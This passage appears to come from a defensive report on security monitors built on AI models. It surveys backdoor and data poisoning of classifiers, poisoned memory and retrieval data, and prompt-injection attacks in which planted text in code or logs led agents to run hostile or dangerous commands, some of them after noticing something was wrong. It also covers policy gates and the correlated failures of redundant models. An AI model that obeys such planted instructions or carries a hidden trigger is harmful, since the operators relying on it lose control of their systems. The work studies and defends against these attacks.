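Karlsen and Eilertsen conclude that a poisoned model can look greatly improved while ignoring everything one user does. The danger is real, but their results may have a simpler explanation. Two different poisoned models both reached 82.7% accuracy, which is exactly 100% minus the 17.3% that Qwen scored before training. This would be expected if the untrained Qwen called every alert malicious and both poisoned models called every alert benign. The paper does not report how the poisoned models classified malicious alerts from other users, which would show whether this happened. If they dismissed those too, a SOC would probably soon notice that its monitor had stopped escalating anything.

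Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence. For *ToxScreen*, they planted triggers in roughly 800 models, including some that classified messages as safe or unsafe. The trigger made these classifiers label harmful messages as safe. The messages were chatbot requests, not security logs, but the failure is the same as a missed attack. The poisoned models still did well on ordinary tasks, so a bank that tested only general performance would have found little wrong. The researchers poisoned 10% of the training examples for most models, a far larger share than in the 2025 study.

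The researchers then searched for the triggers as an auditor might, with access to the model's parameters but not to its training data or a clean copy. Three methods that use the model's gradients never found a planted trigger. Trying about 24,000 candidates one by one found the trigger wherever it worked well, but the researchers had included it among the candidates, and an auditor wouldn't know what to include. Testing every ordered pair of 24,000 tokens would require trying 576 million candidates, and a trigger can be longer than two tokens.

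Hughes and colleagues found that poisoned models often became easier to talk out of their safety rules in general. This is a less direct warning sign, but a model that is unusually easy to persuade gives the auditor a reason to investigate, even if the trigger is never found.

### Tampered models and updates

An attacker can plant the trigger in a model before the bank or utility receives it. In Karlsen and Eilertsen's scenario, a utility's security team downloads a fine-tuned version of the model it already uses because the new version scores better on a benchmark. The attacker only needs to publish an attractive model. Tampering with an established supplier's update is much harder because the attacker needs access to the systems or staff that produce it, but the tampered update reaches every customer at once.

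Adapters, which are smaller add-on files that change a model's behaviour without replacing the whole model, can carry a trigger too. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes malicious adapters of this kind. If a user merges one with a harmless adapter, the merged adapter can keep both the useful skill and the trigger.

A digital signature shows who released a file and whether anyone has changed it since. If the attacker tampered with the model before the supplier signed it, the signature will still be valid. Fine-tuning by the customer may not remove the tampering. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) lists attacks whose triggers persist into a customer's fine-tuning, and one whose trigger emerges only after it. Tests at delivery could miss the second kind.

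A monitor's behavior can also change without a new model. Some language models look up documents in a database before answering, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites research in which a very small number of poisoned entries acted as a trigger. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes documents that corrupt an agent's long-term memory and influence its work weeks later. A security operations center (SOC) assistant that keeps notes on past cases therefore needs a history of changes to those notes, or investigators will have no evidence to examine.

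### Checking what the monitor has learned

Data provenance is a record of where each training example came from and who labelled it. A bank can use this record to limit how much any one account contributes and to remove everything from a source later found to be compromised. But the record cannot expose false readings from a genuine sensor, like those the attacker sent in the chemical-plant simulation. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle* reports that quality filters can remove most poisoned data, but a filter that removed 90% of 2,500 planted documents would still leave 250.

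A frozen reference set is a collection of known attacks and harmless events that the operator keeps out of training and uses to test every new version. It must include attacks, because Kravchik and colleagues designed their poisoning to leave the detector's output on normal data unchanged. An operator could also test each retrained detector on simulated floods along every route, the method Rubinstein and colleagues used to measure the damage from poisoning. With 50 floods on the poisoned route, a healthy detector would miss about 2 and the poisoned one about 14. A detector with a planted trigger would pass this kind of test unless the reference set happened to contain the trigger.

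Delaying the use of new data slows an attacker down. In the worked example, an intruder who raised the level by the full 20% every week could reach 38 times the original after 20 weeks. If the monitor compared each week with the level four weeks earlier, he could reach only 2.5 times. The delay also gives cardholders time to dispute payments before the model learns from them, though this doesn't help against a criminal who never disputes his own payments. However, the delay makes the monitor slower to learn about new kinds of fraud, and a busy December may set off alarms because it differs so much from November.

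Before a new version of the monitor takes over, the operator can run it alongside the previous one on the same events and have people examine the cases where the two versions disagree. This works well for sudden changes, such as a faulty or tampered update, but badly for drift, because each version differs only slightly from the one before. Comparing the new version with one from several months ago would reveal the drift, but also many disagreements with innocent causes.

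Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, is most useful when the operator knows when the trouble began. Accidental failures can also make it necessary, as a faulty CrowdStrike update showed in 2024. After 20 weeks of drift, going back one week would leave the accepted level at 6.1 times the original. Going back 20 weeks would remove the drift but also everything the monitor had learned about new attacks in that time, and retraining on the same data would bring the drift back. The operator therefore has to keep old training data as well as old models, and work out which records to leave out when retraining. A bank that uses a model through a supplier's API may not be able to go back at all, because the supplier decides which versions remain available.

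## When a manipulated monitor can take actions

If a monitor can only raise alarms, an attacker who manipulates it can hide an attack or waste the analysts' time. Some monitors can also block an account, change a firewall rule, stop a program or disconnect a machine. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* that a single wrong response on a control network can disconnect a sensor, trip a relay or stop a controller.

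An attacker can misuse these powers in two ways. One is to get the monitor to do something the attacker has no permission to do, such as opening a gap in the firewall. This usually works only if the monitor is a language model that chooses its own actions. The other is to make harmless activity look hostile, so that the monitor cuts off a customer or a machine that should have stayed connected. This works on any detector with an automatic response, including a fraud scorer that can't read text.

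### Borrowed permissions

Suppose a utility's log-reading assistant uses an account that can change firewall rules. An intruder with an ordinary office account can't change those rules directly, but he can leave text in a log. If the assistant follows an instruction hidden in that text, the firewall receives a valid command from an authorised account.

*Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), a study of agents on supercomputers, lists what ordinary controls miss when an agent has been manipulated. A login check confirms whose account is in use, and file permissions determine what that account may use. Neither shows whether a command came from the operator's request or from text the agent read. A log of the agent's actions doesn't show this either, unless it also records the agent's assigned task.

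*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment on agents that manage server clusters. Crafted requests left misleading entries in the clusters' monitoring data, and the agents read these entries and compromised their own clusters. Cleaning the data before the agents read it blocked these attacks without hurting normal performance.

### Security reviewers that ran hostile code

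In *Double Agents*, which the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, published on 8 July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf examine agents that check other people's software for security problems. They gave untrusted software to two commercial agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Material planted in the software led the agents to run the attacker's program on the user's computer.

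The attack worked on four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. According to The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026), the researchers wrote it for Sonnet 4.6 and used it unchanged on the other three. In some runs, the newer models noticed something was wrong with the program but ran it anyway.

The demonstration has several limits. Both agents were in an optional mode that lets them run commands without asking unless a classifier flags the command as risky. The commands ran directly on the computer, without a sandbox. The attack stopped once the hostile program had run, without trying to gain further access or spread, and The Hacker News knew of no criminal use. A few successful runs show that the attack is possible but not how often it would work.

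The researchers told both companies about the attack, although the work falls outside either company's formal disclosure programme. In February, Anthropic said of a related product, Claude Code Security, that "nothing is applied without human approval", as The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils new AI feature to scan codebases, suggest patches* reports. That statement predates the attack and concerns suggested patches, so it doesn't address the finding.

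The AI Now Institute argues that no model update can fix the problem, because models can't reliably separate data from instructions. It advises against using AI agents in cyber defence and critical infrastructure. That advice seems right for an agent that reads untrusted material and can run any command. But the institute also objects to agents whose output only informs security decisions, which would rule out most language models in a security operations centre. A bank could let an agent read logs without letting it run programs. An attacker could still mislead the agent, but couldn't use it to run his code.

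The other obvious remedy is to have a person approve each command. AI Now warns that people who approve requests all day under time pressure stop examining them. The Hacker News adds that approving every step removes the automation people wanted from the agent.

### Agents that read cloud logs

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) measured how often agents run planted commands. In April 2026, Shah had eight models investigate faults in a cloud system, with tools to read logs and run commands. Shah planted 32 texts in the logs and error reports and tested each one five times per model, for a total of 160 runs per model. The test software intercepted every command before it could do damage.

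Shah repeated the test with an added instruction to report the findings and not carry out any fixes. The last column of the table covers 50 runs per model without that instruction, on logs that contained no attack.

| Model | Ran the planted command: may fix problems | Ran the planted command: told to report only | Ran a dangerous command on harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 44% |
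| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The added instruction brought seven of the models below 2%, but Llama still ran the planted command in 30% of runs. The instruction left the tools in place and relied on the model not to use them. Removing them would bring every figure in the first two columns to zero, and Shah recommends giving agents as few tools as possible.

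Llama also ran dangerous commands in nearly half the runs without an attack. Some of the harmless logs were reports of old incidents that listed repairs already made. An agent that treats such a list as work to do can cause an outage without any attacker.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but in 19.4% of the attack runs it ran dangerous commands of its own. It ran none in the 50 runs on harmless logs, so the planted text probably influenced its repairs. It had recognised the text as an attack in 71.9% of the runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro removed the obviously malicious part of a command and ran the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system.

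Commercial filters did not help much. Microsoft's detected 1 of the 32 texts and Google's detected none, but both recognised the texts when Shah submitted them without the surrounding log. A bank that tests its filter on injections without log data around them would therefore overestimate how well the filter works.

Shah calls the results an upper bound for agents with more limited tools, since the tested agents could run any command. Shah also wrote the texts by hand, sorted the commands with unvalidated patterns, and did not test any commercial debugging agent.

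### Testing a policy gate

A policy gate is ordinary program code that checks a model's proposed action against trusted records before the action can run. In *NetInjectBench* (July 2026), Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues compared a policy gate with several other defences, using 130 scenarios they wrote about running a computer network. Forty scenarios contained no attack. In another 40, a ticket, alert or log contained a blunt command, and in 40 more it contained a false claim of authority, such as a forged approval. The last 10 involved legitimate changes that someone had approved.

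In each scenario the model received an operator's task and the accompanying text, then chose one of six simulated tools. Four were low-risk, such as those for fetching logs or opening a ticket. One revealed the network's layout, and one changed its configuration. Running the 80 attack scenarios on three small open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, gave 240 attack instances. The table shows how often the system took an unsafe action and how many approved changes it carried out.

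| Defence | Blunt commands | False authority | All attacks | Approved changes carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 97.5% | 82.5% | 30 of 30 |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 13.4% | 37.8% | 25.6% | 30 of 30 |
| Instructions repeated after the text | 10.8% | 32.5% | 21.7% | not tested |
| Text marked as untrusted | 8.3% | 28.3% | 18.3% | not tested |
| Model as judge | 5.0% | 15.0% | 10.0% | not tested |
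| Fixed block on configuration changes | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Policy gate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30 of 30 |

The judge was a second call to the same model, given the task and the proposed action but not the planted text. Unsafe actions got through in 10.0% of cases on average, but the rate was 28.75% with Qwen, 1.25% with Mistral and zero with Llama. Qwen accounted for 23 of the 24 failures. A utility that had tested the judge only with Llama would have seen no failures and thought the problem was solved.

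The fixed block rejected every configuration change, including the approved ones, which makes it useless for running a network. It also let through 12 unsafe actions, all requests for the network's layout, which would help an intruder plan the next move. The researchers had blocked the tool that could do the most damage but not the one that reveals the layout.

The gate worked as follows:

1. The model proposes a tool and its arguments, such as a device and a new configuration. Nothing runs yet.
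2. The gate checks that the tool exists and that the proposal has all the required arguments.
3. If the tool is low-risk, the gate lets it run. Requests for the network's layout have to meet a separate restriction.
4. If the tool changes a configuration, the gate looks up the approval record. The record must show an approved status, an open maintenance window and a change request number. The tool, device and configuration must match those in the record.
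5. If anything is missing or doesn't match, the gate rejects the proposal and takes a safe action instead, usually fetching logs.

An attacker can write in a ticket that the head of operations has approved the change, but the gate never reads the ticket. With the gate in place, the final action still helped with the operator's task in 99.2% of the attack instances. In the scenarios without an attack, the undefended models took 2 unsafe actions in 120, and the gate allowed none.

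The researchers found no failures in 240 instances and put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 1.58%. For zero failures in n trials, their formula reduces to z² ÷ (n + z²), where z is 1.96. Here that gives 3.84 ÷ 243.84. The bound is less informative than it looks because none of the attacks came with a valid approval record, so a forged approval could succeed only if the gate's code had a bug. A thousand more attacks of the same kind would lower the bound without making the gate safer.

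In a better check, Shayoni and colleagues tampered with the records. The gate allowed all 10 valid approvals and blocked all 90 faulty ones, which had errors such as the wrong device or an expired maintenance window.

The three models are small and old, and a current frontier model would probably do better with the defences that depend on the model's own judgement. The gate's decisions about configuration changes depend on the records, whichever model proposes the change. But the benchmark stops at the first action, so it doesn't test whether an agent that safely fetches a log and finds hostile text in it then goes wrong at the next step. The gate would still check that step, but it can't prevent a bad diagnosis.

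### Approval records and emergencies

Shayoni and colleagues' result assumes that the attacker knows how the gate works and can write convincing forgeries in tickets, but can't alter the approval records. An intruder who steals an approver's login can create a genuine approval, and the gate will accept it. The gate will also accept outdated or mistaken approvals. The agent's own account is a weakness that is easy to overlook. If the account can create or edit approvals, hidden text can lead the agent to approve a change before proposing it.

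Approval records suit planned maintenance better than emergencies. When a monitor tries to block an intruder, there is no maintenance window or change request, so this gate would stop the response along with the attacks. A gate for a security monitor needs to check other records, such as a list of responses the company has approved in advance and a list of machines the monitor may never disconnect.

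Koutidis and colleagues built a system like this. The model chooses from a short list of responses, such as blocking an address, quarantining a file or disabling a user, and supplies the target, but it can't write the command. Ordinary code checks the target's format, fills in a prepared command and scans the result for forbidden elements. This prevents hidden text from introducing a new command, but the researchers acknowledge that the attacker may still influence which response and target the model chooses. The address of a bank's payment processor has the same format as an intruder's, so the monitor could block it unless the code also checks a list of protected addresses.

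Their system also uses a filter to screen the text before the model reads it. The filter raised the median time per request from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, and the researchers recommend human approval or a delayed response instead of immediate control.

*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a SOC system that sorts responses by how easily people can undo them. The agent can gather information without asking. It can take reversible actions, such as quarantining an inbox, after a second agent checks its reasoning. A third tier covers high-stakes, irreversible actions, such as disconnecting a machine or shutting down part of a network. Disconnecting a machine is irreversible in the sense that plugging it back in doesn't restore the payments that failed in the meantime.

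### Provoked false alarms

Flooding analysts with alarms is an old tactic. *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary*, from 2004, describes a "nuisance" attacker who keeps setting off alarms until the administrators ignore them or turn them off. *APHRODITE*, from 2006, warns of floods of alarms that hide a real attack. If the monitor responds automatically, though, a single false alarm can interrupt the service.

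Suppose a bank's monitor locks an online account after several suspicious login attempts. Someone with a list of usernames can lock out thousands of customers without guessing a password, even though the monitor follows its rules every time. A policy gate would also approve each lock if it checks only that the account exists and that the monitor is allowed to lock accounts.

The operator can limit how many actions the monitor takes. Koutidis and colleagues cap the number of responses in each cycle and make the system wait before repeating a response against the same target. But an attacker can use decoys to reach the cap just before the real attack. So when the monitor reaches the cap, it should pass the remaining alarms to people and raise a separate alarm that the cap has been reached.

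### When automatic action pays

The comparison of costs used earlier for events without a verdict also applies to alarms. If p is the probability that an alarm is a real attack, C the cost of a wrong block and L the loss that a correct block prevents, blocking is cheaper when:

p > C ÷ (C + L)

If a wrong block costs €50 and a correct one prevents a loss of €2,000, blocking on every alarm saves money only when more than 2.4% of alarms are real (50 ÷ 2,050). In the bank from the earlier example, only about 1% are. Blocking on every alarm there would prevent about €19,800 of losses a day and cost about €50,000 in wrong blocks.

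At these costs, the bank can tolerate 40 false alarms for every real one, but it gets about 100. To justify blocking payments on every alarm, it would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 0.1% to about 0.04%. It could instead block automatically only when the model's score is high, if more than 2.4% of past alarms with such scores were real. A milder response could also work. If asking the customer to confirm the payment costs €5 and prevents only half the loss, the threshold falls to 5 ÷ 1,005, or 0.5%. About 1% of alarms are real, so the bank can ask for confirmation on every one.

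L depends on what would happen without the automatic block. If an analyst would reach the alarm within 20 minutes and stop most of the theft, the automatic block prevents only what the thief would take in those 20 minutes. If that is €200, the threshold rises to 20%. As attackers get faster, L rises and the threshold falls. This is the best argument for letting a monitor act alone.

An attacker can also lower p. Suppose the bank has reduced its false alarms to 100 a day, with 10 real attacks. About 9% of its alarms are real, and automatic blocking saves €15,000 a day. An attacker who provokes another 900 false alarms a day pushes p back to 1% and costs the bank €45,000 a day in wrong blocks, without stealing anything. A cap of 200 automatic blocks a day would limit the cost of wrong blocks to €10,000 a day, but some real attacks would then have to wait for an analyst.

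The formula covers provoked alarms but not borrowed permissions, which put the bank at risk even on days with no alarms. If an attacker is expected to take control of the monitor's actions h times a year and does damage D each time, the bank should subtract hD from its annual savings from automatic blocking. Those savings are about €5.5 million at €15,000 a day, so a hijack that did €50 million of damage would cancel them if it happened once every nine years. Nobody has a good estimate of h, because the tests measure how often attempts succeed, not how often criminals will try. The bank has more control over D. If the monitor can only hold individual payments, and misusing that power would cost at most €1 million each time, attackers would have to hijack it more than five times a year before the losses exceeded the savings.

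## How much protection a second model adds

A second fraud model often adds less protection than its miss rate suggests, because some attacks are hard for almost any model to spot. A bank whose model misses 5.9% of attacks might buy a second model with the same miss rate. If the second model is no worse than usual at spotting the attacks that the first one misses, the pair will miss 5.9% of 5.9%, which is 0.35%, or about one attack in 290. If it is worse at spotting those attacks, the pair will miss more.

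### When the same attacks are hard for both

Suppose that 90% of attacks are easy and either model misses 1% of them. The other 10% are hard, and either model misses half. Each model then misses 5.9% overall (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%). Suppose also that within each group, one model's mistakes have nothing to do with the other's. Both models miss an easy attack 0.01% of the time and a hard one 25% of the time, so the pair misses:

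0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 25% = 2.5%

This is seven times the naive figure, and hard attacks account for nearly all of it. An attacker who learns which attacks are hard and uses only those gets past both models 25% of the time.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, derived the general rule at NASA while studying another problem. Engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and letting the programs vote, much as they already installed spare hardware. Let θ(x) be the share of all programs that fail on input x. If someone picks two programs at random and runs them on the same input, then on average:

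P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The mean and variance are taken over the inputs that occur in use. In the bank's case, the squared mean is 0.35% and the variance is 2.16%, which add up to the 2.5% above. The variance depends on how unevenly difficulty is spread across inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Low failure rates therefore don't make failures independent, as Eckhardt and Lee stress.

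The gap widens with more versions. In one illustration, 98.98% of inputs cause no failure in any program, and the average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. A majority vote among five programs cuts failures about a hundredfold, whereas the formula that assumes independent failures gives a cut of more than a hundred-thousandfold. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs, rather than the 5 that would be enough if failures were independent. The illustration uses an invented spread of difficulty, since nobody had measured the real one.

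The rule describes the average over all the pairs of programs someone might pick. A particular pair can do better or worse. For example, two programs that fail on entirely different inputs never fail together.

### When different attacks are hard for each

The bank might do better with a second model that works in a different way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the analysis to programs that teams develop by different methods. Each method now has its own difficulty, a(x) and b(x), and the formula becomes:

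P(both fail) = mean of a × mean of b + covariance of a and b

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if the inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then does better than it would if the two methods failed independently.

The table applies this to the bank. Each model still misses 5.9% of attacks, because it misses half of its hardest tenth and 1% of the rest. Only the overlap between the two models' hardest tenths changes.

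| Share of attacks that are hard for both | Pair's miss rate on the usual mix | Pair's miss rate if the attacker picks the hardest cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (complete overlap) | 2.5% | 25% |
| 5% | 1.3% | 25% |
| 1% | 0.35% | 25% |
| None | 0.11% | 0.5% |

The naive figure of 0.35% is correct when 1% of attacks are hard for both models, which is the overlap expected by chance. The models' failures are then independent on average, and a test on past attacks would confirm it. But an attacker who finds one of those attacks still gets through a quarter of the time. Reducing the overlap improves the average, but the attacker's best success rate stays at a quarter until no attack is hard for both models.

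An attacker who can't identify the hard cases has to keep guessing. If he makes 100 varied attempts drawn from the usual mix, his chance of getting at least one past both models is 92% with complete overlap and 10% with none. Nearly every failed attempt also sets off an alarm, which gives the bank a chance to stop him before he reaches 100.

### People and AI agents writing the same program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work, then ran every program on the same million random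 test cases.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed only 9,656 times in a million tests. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, more than one would have failed on about 130 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, nearly ten times as many, and on two of them eight programs failed together.

About half the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, but rounding can make the results differ in borderline cases. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The students' different schooling didn't prevent shared faults, since every one in the early analysis turned up at both universities. But programs with the same mistake don't always fail together. The cosine mistake made more than one program fail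 on the same test only eight times.

Knight and Leveson studied a single small problem and concluded only that multi-version programming may still work, but may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts. Even this conclusion annoyed some supporters of the method. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had made inaccurate statements about their work.

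In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They had agents write 48 programs from the same interceptor specification, using different agent systems, models and programming languages, and again ran a million random tests. A single program failed 387 times on average. Taking the majority answer of three programs reduced the average to 131.

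Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that the approach is useful with coding agents, but they also report substantial common failure. Both claims are fair. Cutting failures by two-thirds is worthwhile if an extra program costs little, and 11,844 of the voting groups never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, groups of three would have averaged less than one failure in a million tests. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that were unusually hard or ambiguous.

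*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports similar results from a larger test, which covered 224 programming problems, twelve models and five languages. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the reliability gain that would be possible if the programs failed independently, and groups of five achieved 44%. Mixing models clearly helped, since the figure fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model.

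### Mistakes that language models share

A language model used as a monitor makes a new judgement each time, unlike a program written by an AI agent, which is fixed before anyone tests it. Researchers have measured how often different models err on the same cases, mostly using exam questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking.

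These numbers measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. A monitor that labels events hostile or harmless has only one way to get an attack wrong, so two monitors that both miss it always give the same answer. The 60% therefore can't be used in the formula for the joint miss rate. It is evidence that models have learned similar misconceptions, which makes shared misses likely, but it doesn't measure how often they happen.

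Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured shared failure more directly and looked for what predicts it. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and used compression to measure how alike each pair of models' texts were, since texts with common patterns take less space when compressed together. They then gave the models ten unrelated tests and measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answer, beyond what chance and the pair's error rates would produce.

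Pairs of models whose texts differed more, as measured by compression, shared fewer failures on all ten tests. The average association between text difference and shared failures was −0.216 on a scale from −1 to 1, after allowing for the models' ability and for similarity in meaning. The shared-failure score, where 0 is chance, was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different, so even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance. Similarity in meaning alone did not clearly predict shared failures, so a buyer who reads two models' answers and thinks they sound different learns little about whether the models fail together. The compression measure is a better predictor, but still a weak one.

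### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. They also report that Goel and colleagues, working separately with another measure, found that models' mistakes were more alike when the models were more capable.

Among the 71 models, two from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than two otherwise similar models from different companies. Raising one model's accuracy by a standard deviation (a typical difference between models) added more than 5 points. In the collection of 349 models, sharing a company added about 7 points and a standard deviation of accuracy added just over 1. The benefit of choosing another supplier therefore ranges from very small to substantial.

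Any errors in the answer key would account for part of the trend. Where the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same mistake. As models improve, these cases make up a larger share of their recorded mistakes. Key errors seem unlikely to explain the whole trend, because it also appears when models rate job applicants, a task without an answer key, though the researchers used their own ratings as the standard there.

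Two models can miss fewer attacks together even as their mistakes become more similar, because better models make fewer mistakes. Suppose the bank's two models improve until each misses 2% of attacks, while the correlation between their misses rises from 0.39 in the original example to 0.6. The share of attacks that both miss falls from 2.5% to 1.2%. However, adding the second model now cuts misses by about 40%, whereas before it cut them by more than half.

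### How many independent models a group is worth

A common way to express this is to ask how many fully independent models would do as well as the group. If N models' errors have the same variance and any two have correlation r, averaging their answers reduces the variance as much as averaging this many independent models:

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)r)

Ten models count as ten independent models if their errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), but as only about 1.4 if the correlation is 0.7. Adding more models at r = 0.7 barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ r, or about 1.43.

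*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured r on true-or-false questions and found a correlation of about 0.70 between copies of one small model. A market in which ten copies bet on the answers was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy at 70.2%, and accuracy stayed flat with up to 40 copies. Between models from four different families, the correlation was about 0.40, so ten such models would count as 2.2 independent ones.

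One cause of the correlation between copies is that developers often train a model to prefer the kind of answers people rate highly. In one family of models, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion parameters, and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion. It also makes models more pleasant to use, so most models a bank can buy have probably had it.

The formula describes averages, but a bank with two monitors wants to know how often both miss. If each monitor has miss rate m and their misses have correlation r, the joint miss rate is m² + r × m(1 − m). The table uses m = 5.9%.

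| Correlation between misses | Two monitors count as | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.35% |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.5% |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.6% |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 4.2% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 5.9% |

The correlation of 0.39 in the bank's example happens to be close to what Begin and colleagues found between model families, which suggests that the example is plausible. Their models were small and old, and they chose questions about popular misconceptions, which probably increased the correlation.

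*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a higher figure for larger models. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated probabilities for 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which would make the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Part of this correlation must come from the questions. If an event is as unpredictable as a coin toss and all three models estimate 50%, their errors are identical whatever the outcome. Spiro cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, who face the same difficulty, so weaknesses shared by the models probably explain much of the rest.

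These correlations come from exam questions, forecasts, job applications and programming problems, not from security tasks. In the phishing study by Koide and colleagues, planted text made GPT-5 miss 8.9% of real phishing pages and Gemma 3 miss 20.4%, even with layered defences. Those rates alone don't show how often both models miss the same page, which might be anywhere from 0% to 8.9% of pages. If the misses were independent, the figure would be 1.8%, but there is no particular reason to expect independence. Any bank that tests two models on the same attacks can measure the overlap by recording which attacks each model misses.

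### Why one manipulation can work on several models

The attacks discussed so far were hard or easy to detect by nature, but a determined attacker makes his attack hard to detect on purpose. He develops a disguise or a planted text against a model he can experiment with, hoping it will also work on the model he wants to beat. Researchers call it transfer when an attack developed on one model works on another.

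Separately built models can miss the same attacks because they have a lot in common. Two fraud models trained on similar payments learn similar boundaries between normal and suspicious, so a payment that gets past one has a good chance of getting past the other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists what two language models may share: training data, a common ancestor model, training procedures, and the software and instructions around the model. Each is a source of shared weaknesses. For example, if both monitors paste log entries into the same poorly designed prompt, an attack that exploits the prompt may work on both, even if the models come from different companies.

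The AI Now Institute's attack on security agents transferred without changes between models from two companies. Claims that a phishing page was for teaching or research also misled both GPT-5 and Grok, though they misled Grok much more often.

Other manipulations did not transfer between models. The misleading story that changed most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's malware verdicts to benign had no such effect on GPT-5.5 Pro or Claude Opus 4.7. The text that stopped Claude from analysing a malicious package did not stop ChatGPT. How well the second-model judge worked in *NetInjectBench* also depended heavily on which model was used.

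Lies don't always transfer between models, even though a believable lie, unlike a quirk of one model's parameters, could fool any reader. The malware story was a lie, and two of the three models detected it. Whether a lie transfers probably depends on whether a model can check the claim against other evidence, as with the false comments in program code. If a second model has only a single log entry, it would be no more able to detect the lie than the first.

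If a manipulation that fools one model doesn't fool the other, the attacker can still try to attack both at once. Against two numerical detectors, he searches for a change that brings both scores below their thresholds. This adds a condition to the search and usually forces him to give up more of what the attack would gain. Against two language models, he can plant a separate message for each in the same email, though each model may find the message meant for the other suspicious.

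Littlewood and Strigini, in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, note that security specialists often consider identical spares useless against a systematic attack and doubt that diverse ones help much. They argue that probability is still the right tool, because nobody knows in advance which attacks will come or what the attacker will find out. This seems right, provided the probabilities account for attackers who adapt. A miss rate measured on last year's attacks doesn't do this, because those attackers were trying to beat last year's monitor.

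### Alarm if either flags, or only if both do

Two monitors produce two verdicts, and the bank has to decide what to do when they differ. If it raises an alarm when either one flags an event, an attack gets through only if both miss it, but the false alarms of both monitors reach the analysts. If it raises an alarm only when both flag the event, most false alarms disappear and either monitor's miss becomes the pair's miss. With joint miss rate J and joint false-alarm rate K, and with each monitor having miss rate m and false-alarm rate f, the results are:

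- either flags: miss rate J, false-alarm rate 2f − K
- both flag: miss rate 2m − J, false-alarm rate K

False alarms can be correlated too, because some harmless events, such as a customer buying a car abroad at three in the morning, are unusual enough that any model might flag them. The table uses the earlier example of a bank with a million events a day, ten of them hostile. Each monitor misses 5.9% of attacks and flags 0.1% of harmless events. The correlated rows use the overlap from the original example for misses and a correlation of 0.4 for false alarms.

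| Rule | Miss rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 5.9% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Either flags, independent errors | 0.35% | 2,000 | 0.5% |
| Either flags, correlated errors | 2.5% | 1,600 | 0.6% |
| Both flag, independent errors | 11.5% | 1 | 90% |
| Both flag, correlated errors | 9.3% | 400 | 2.2% |

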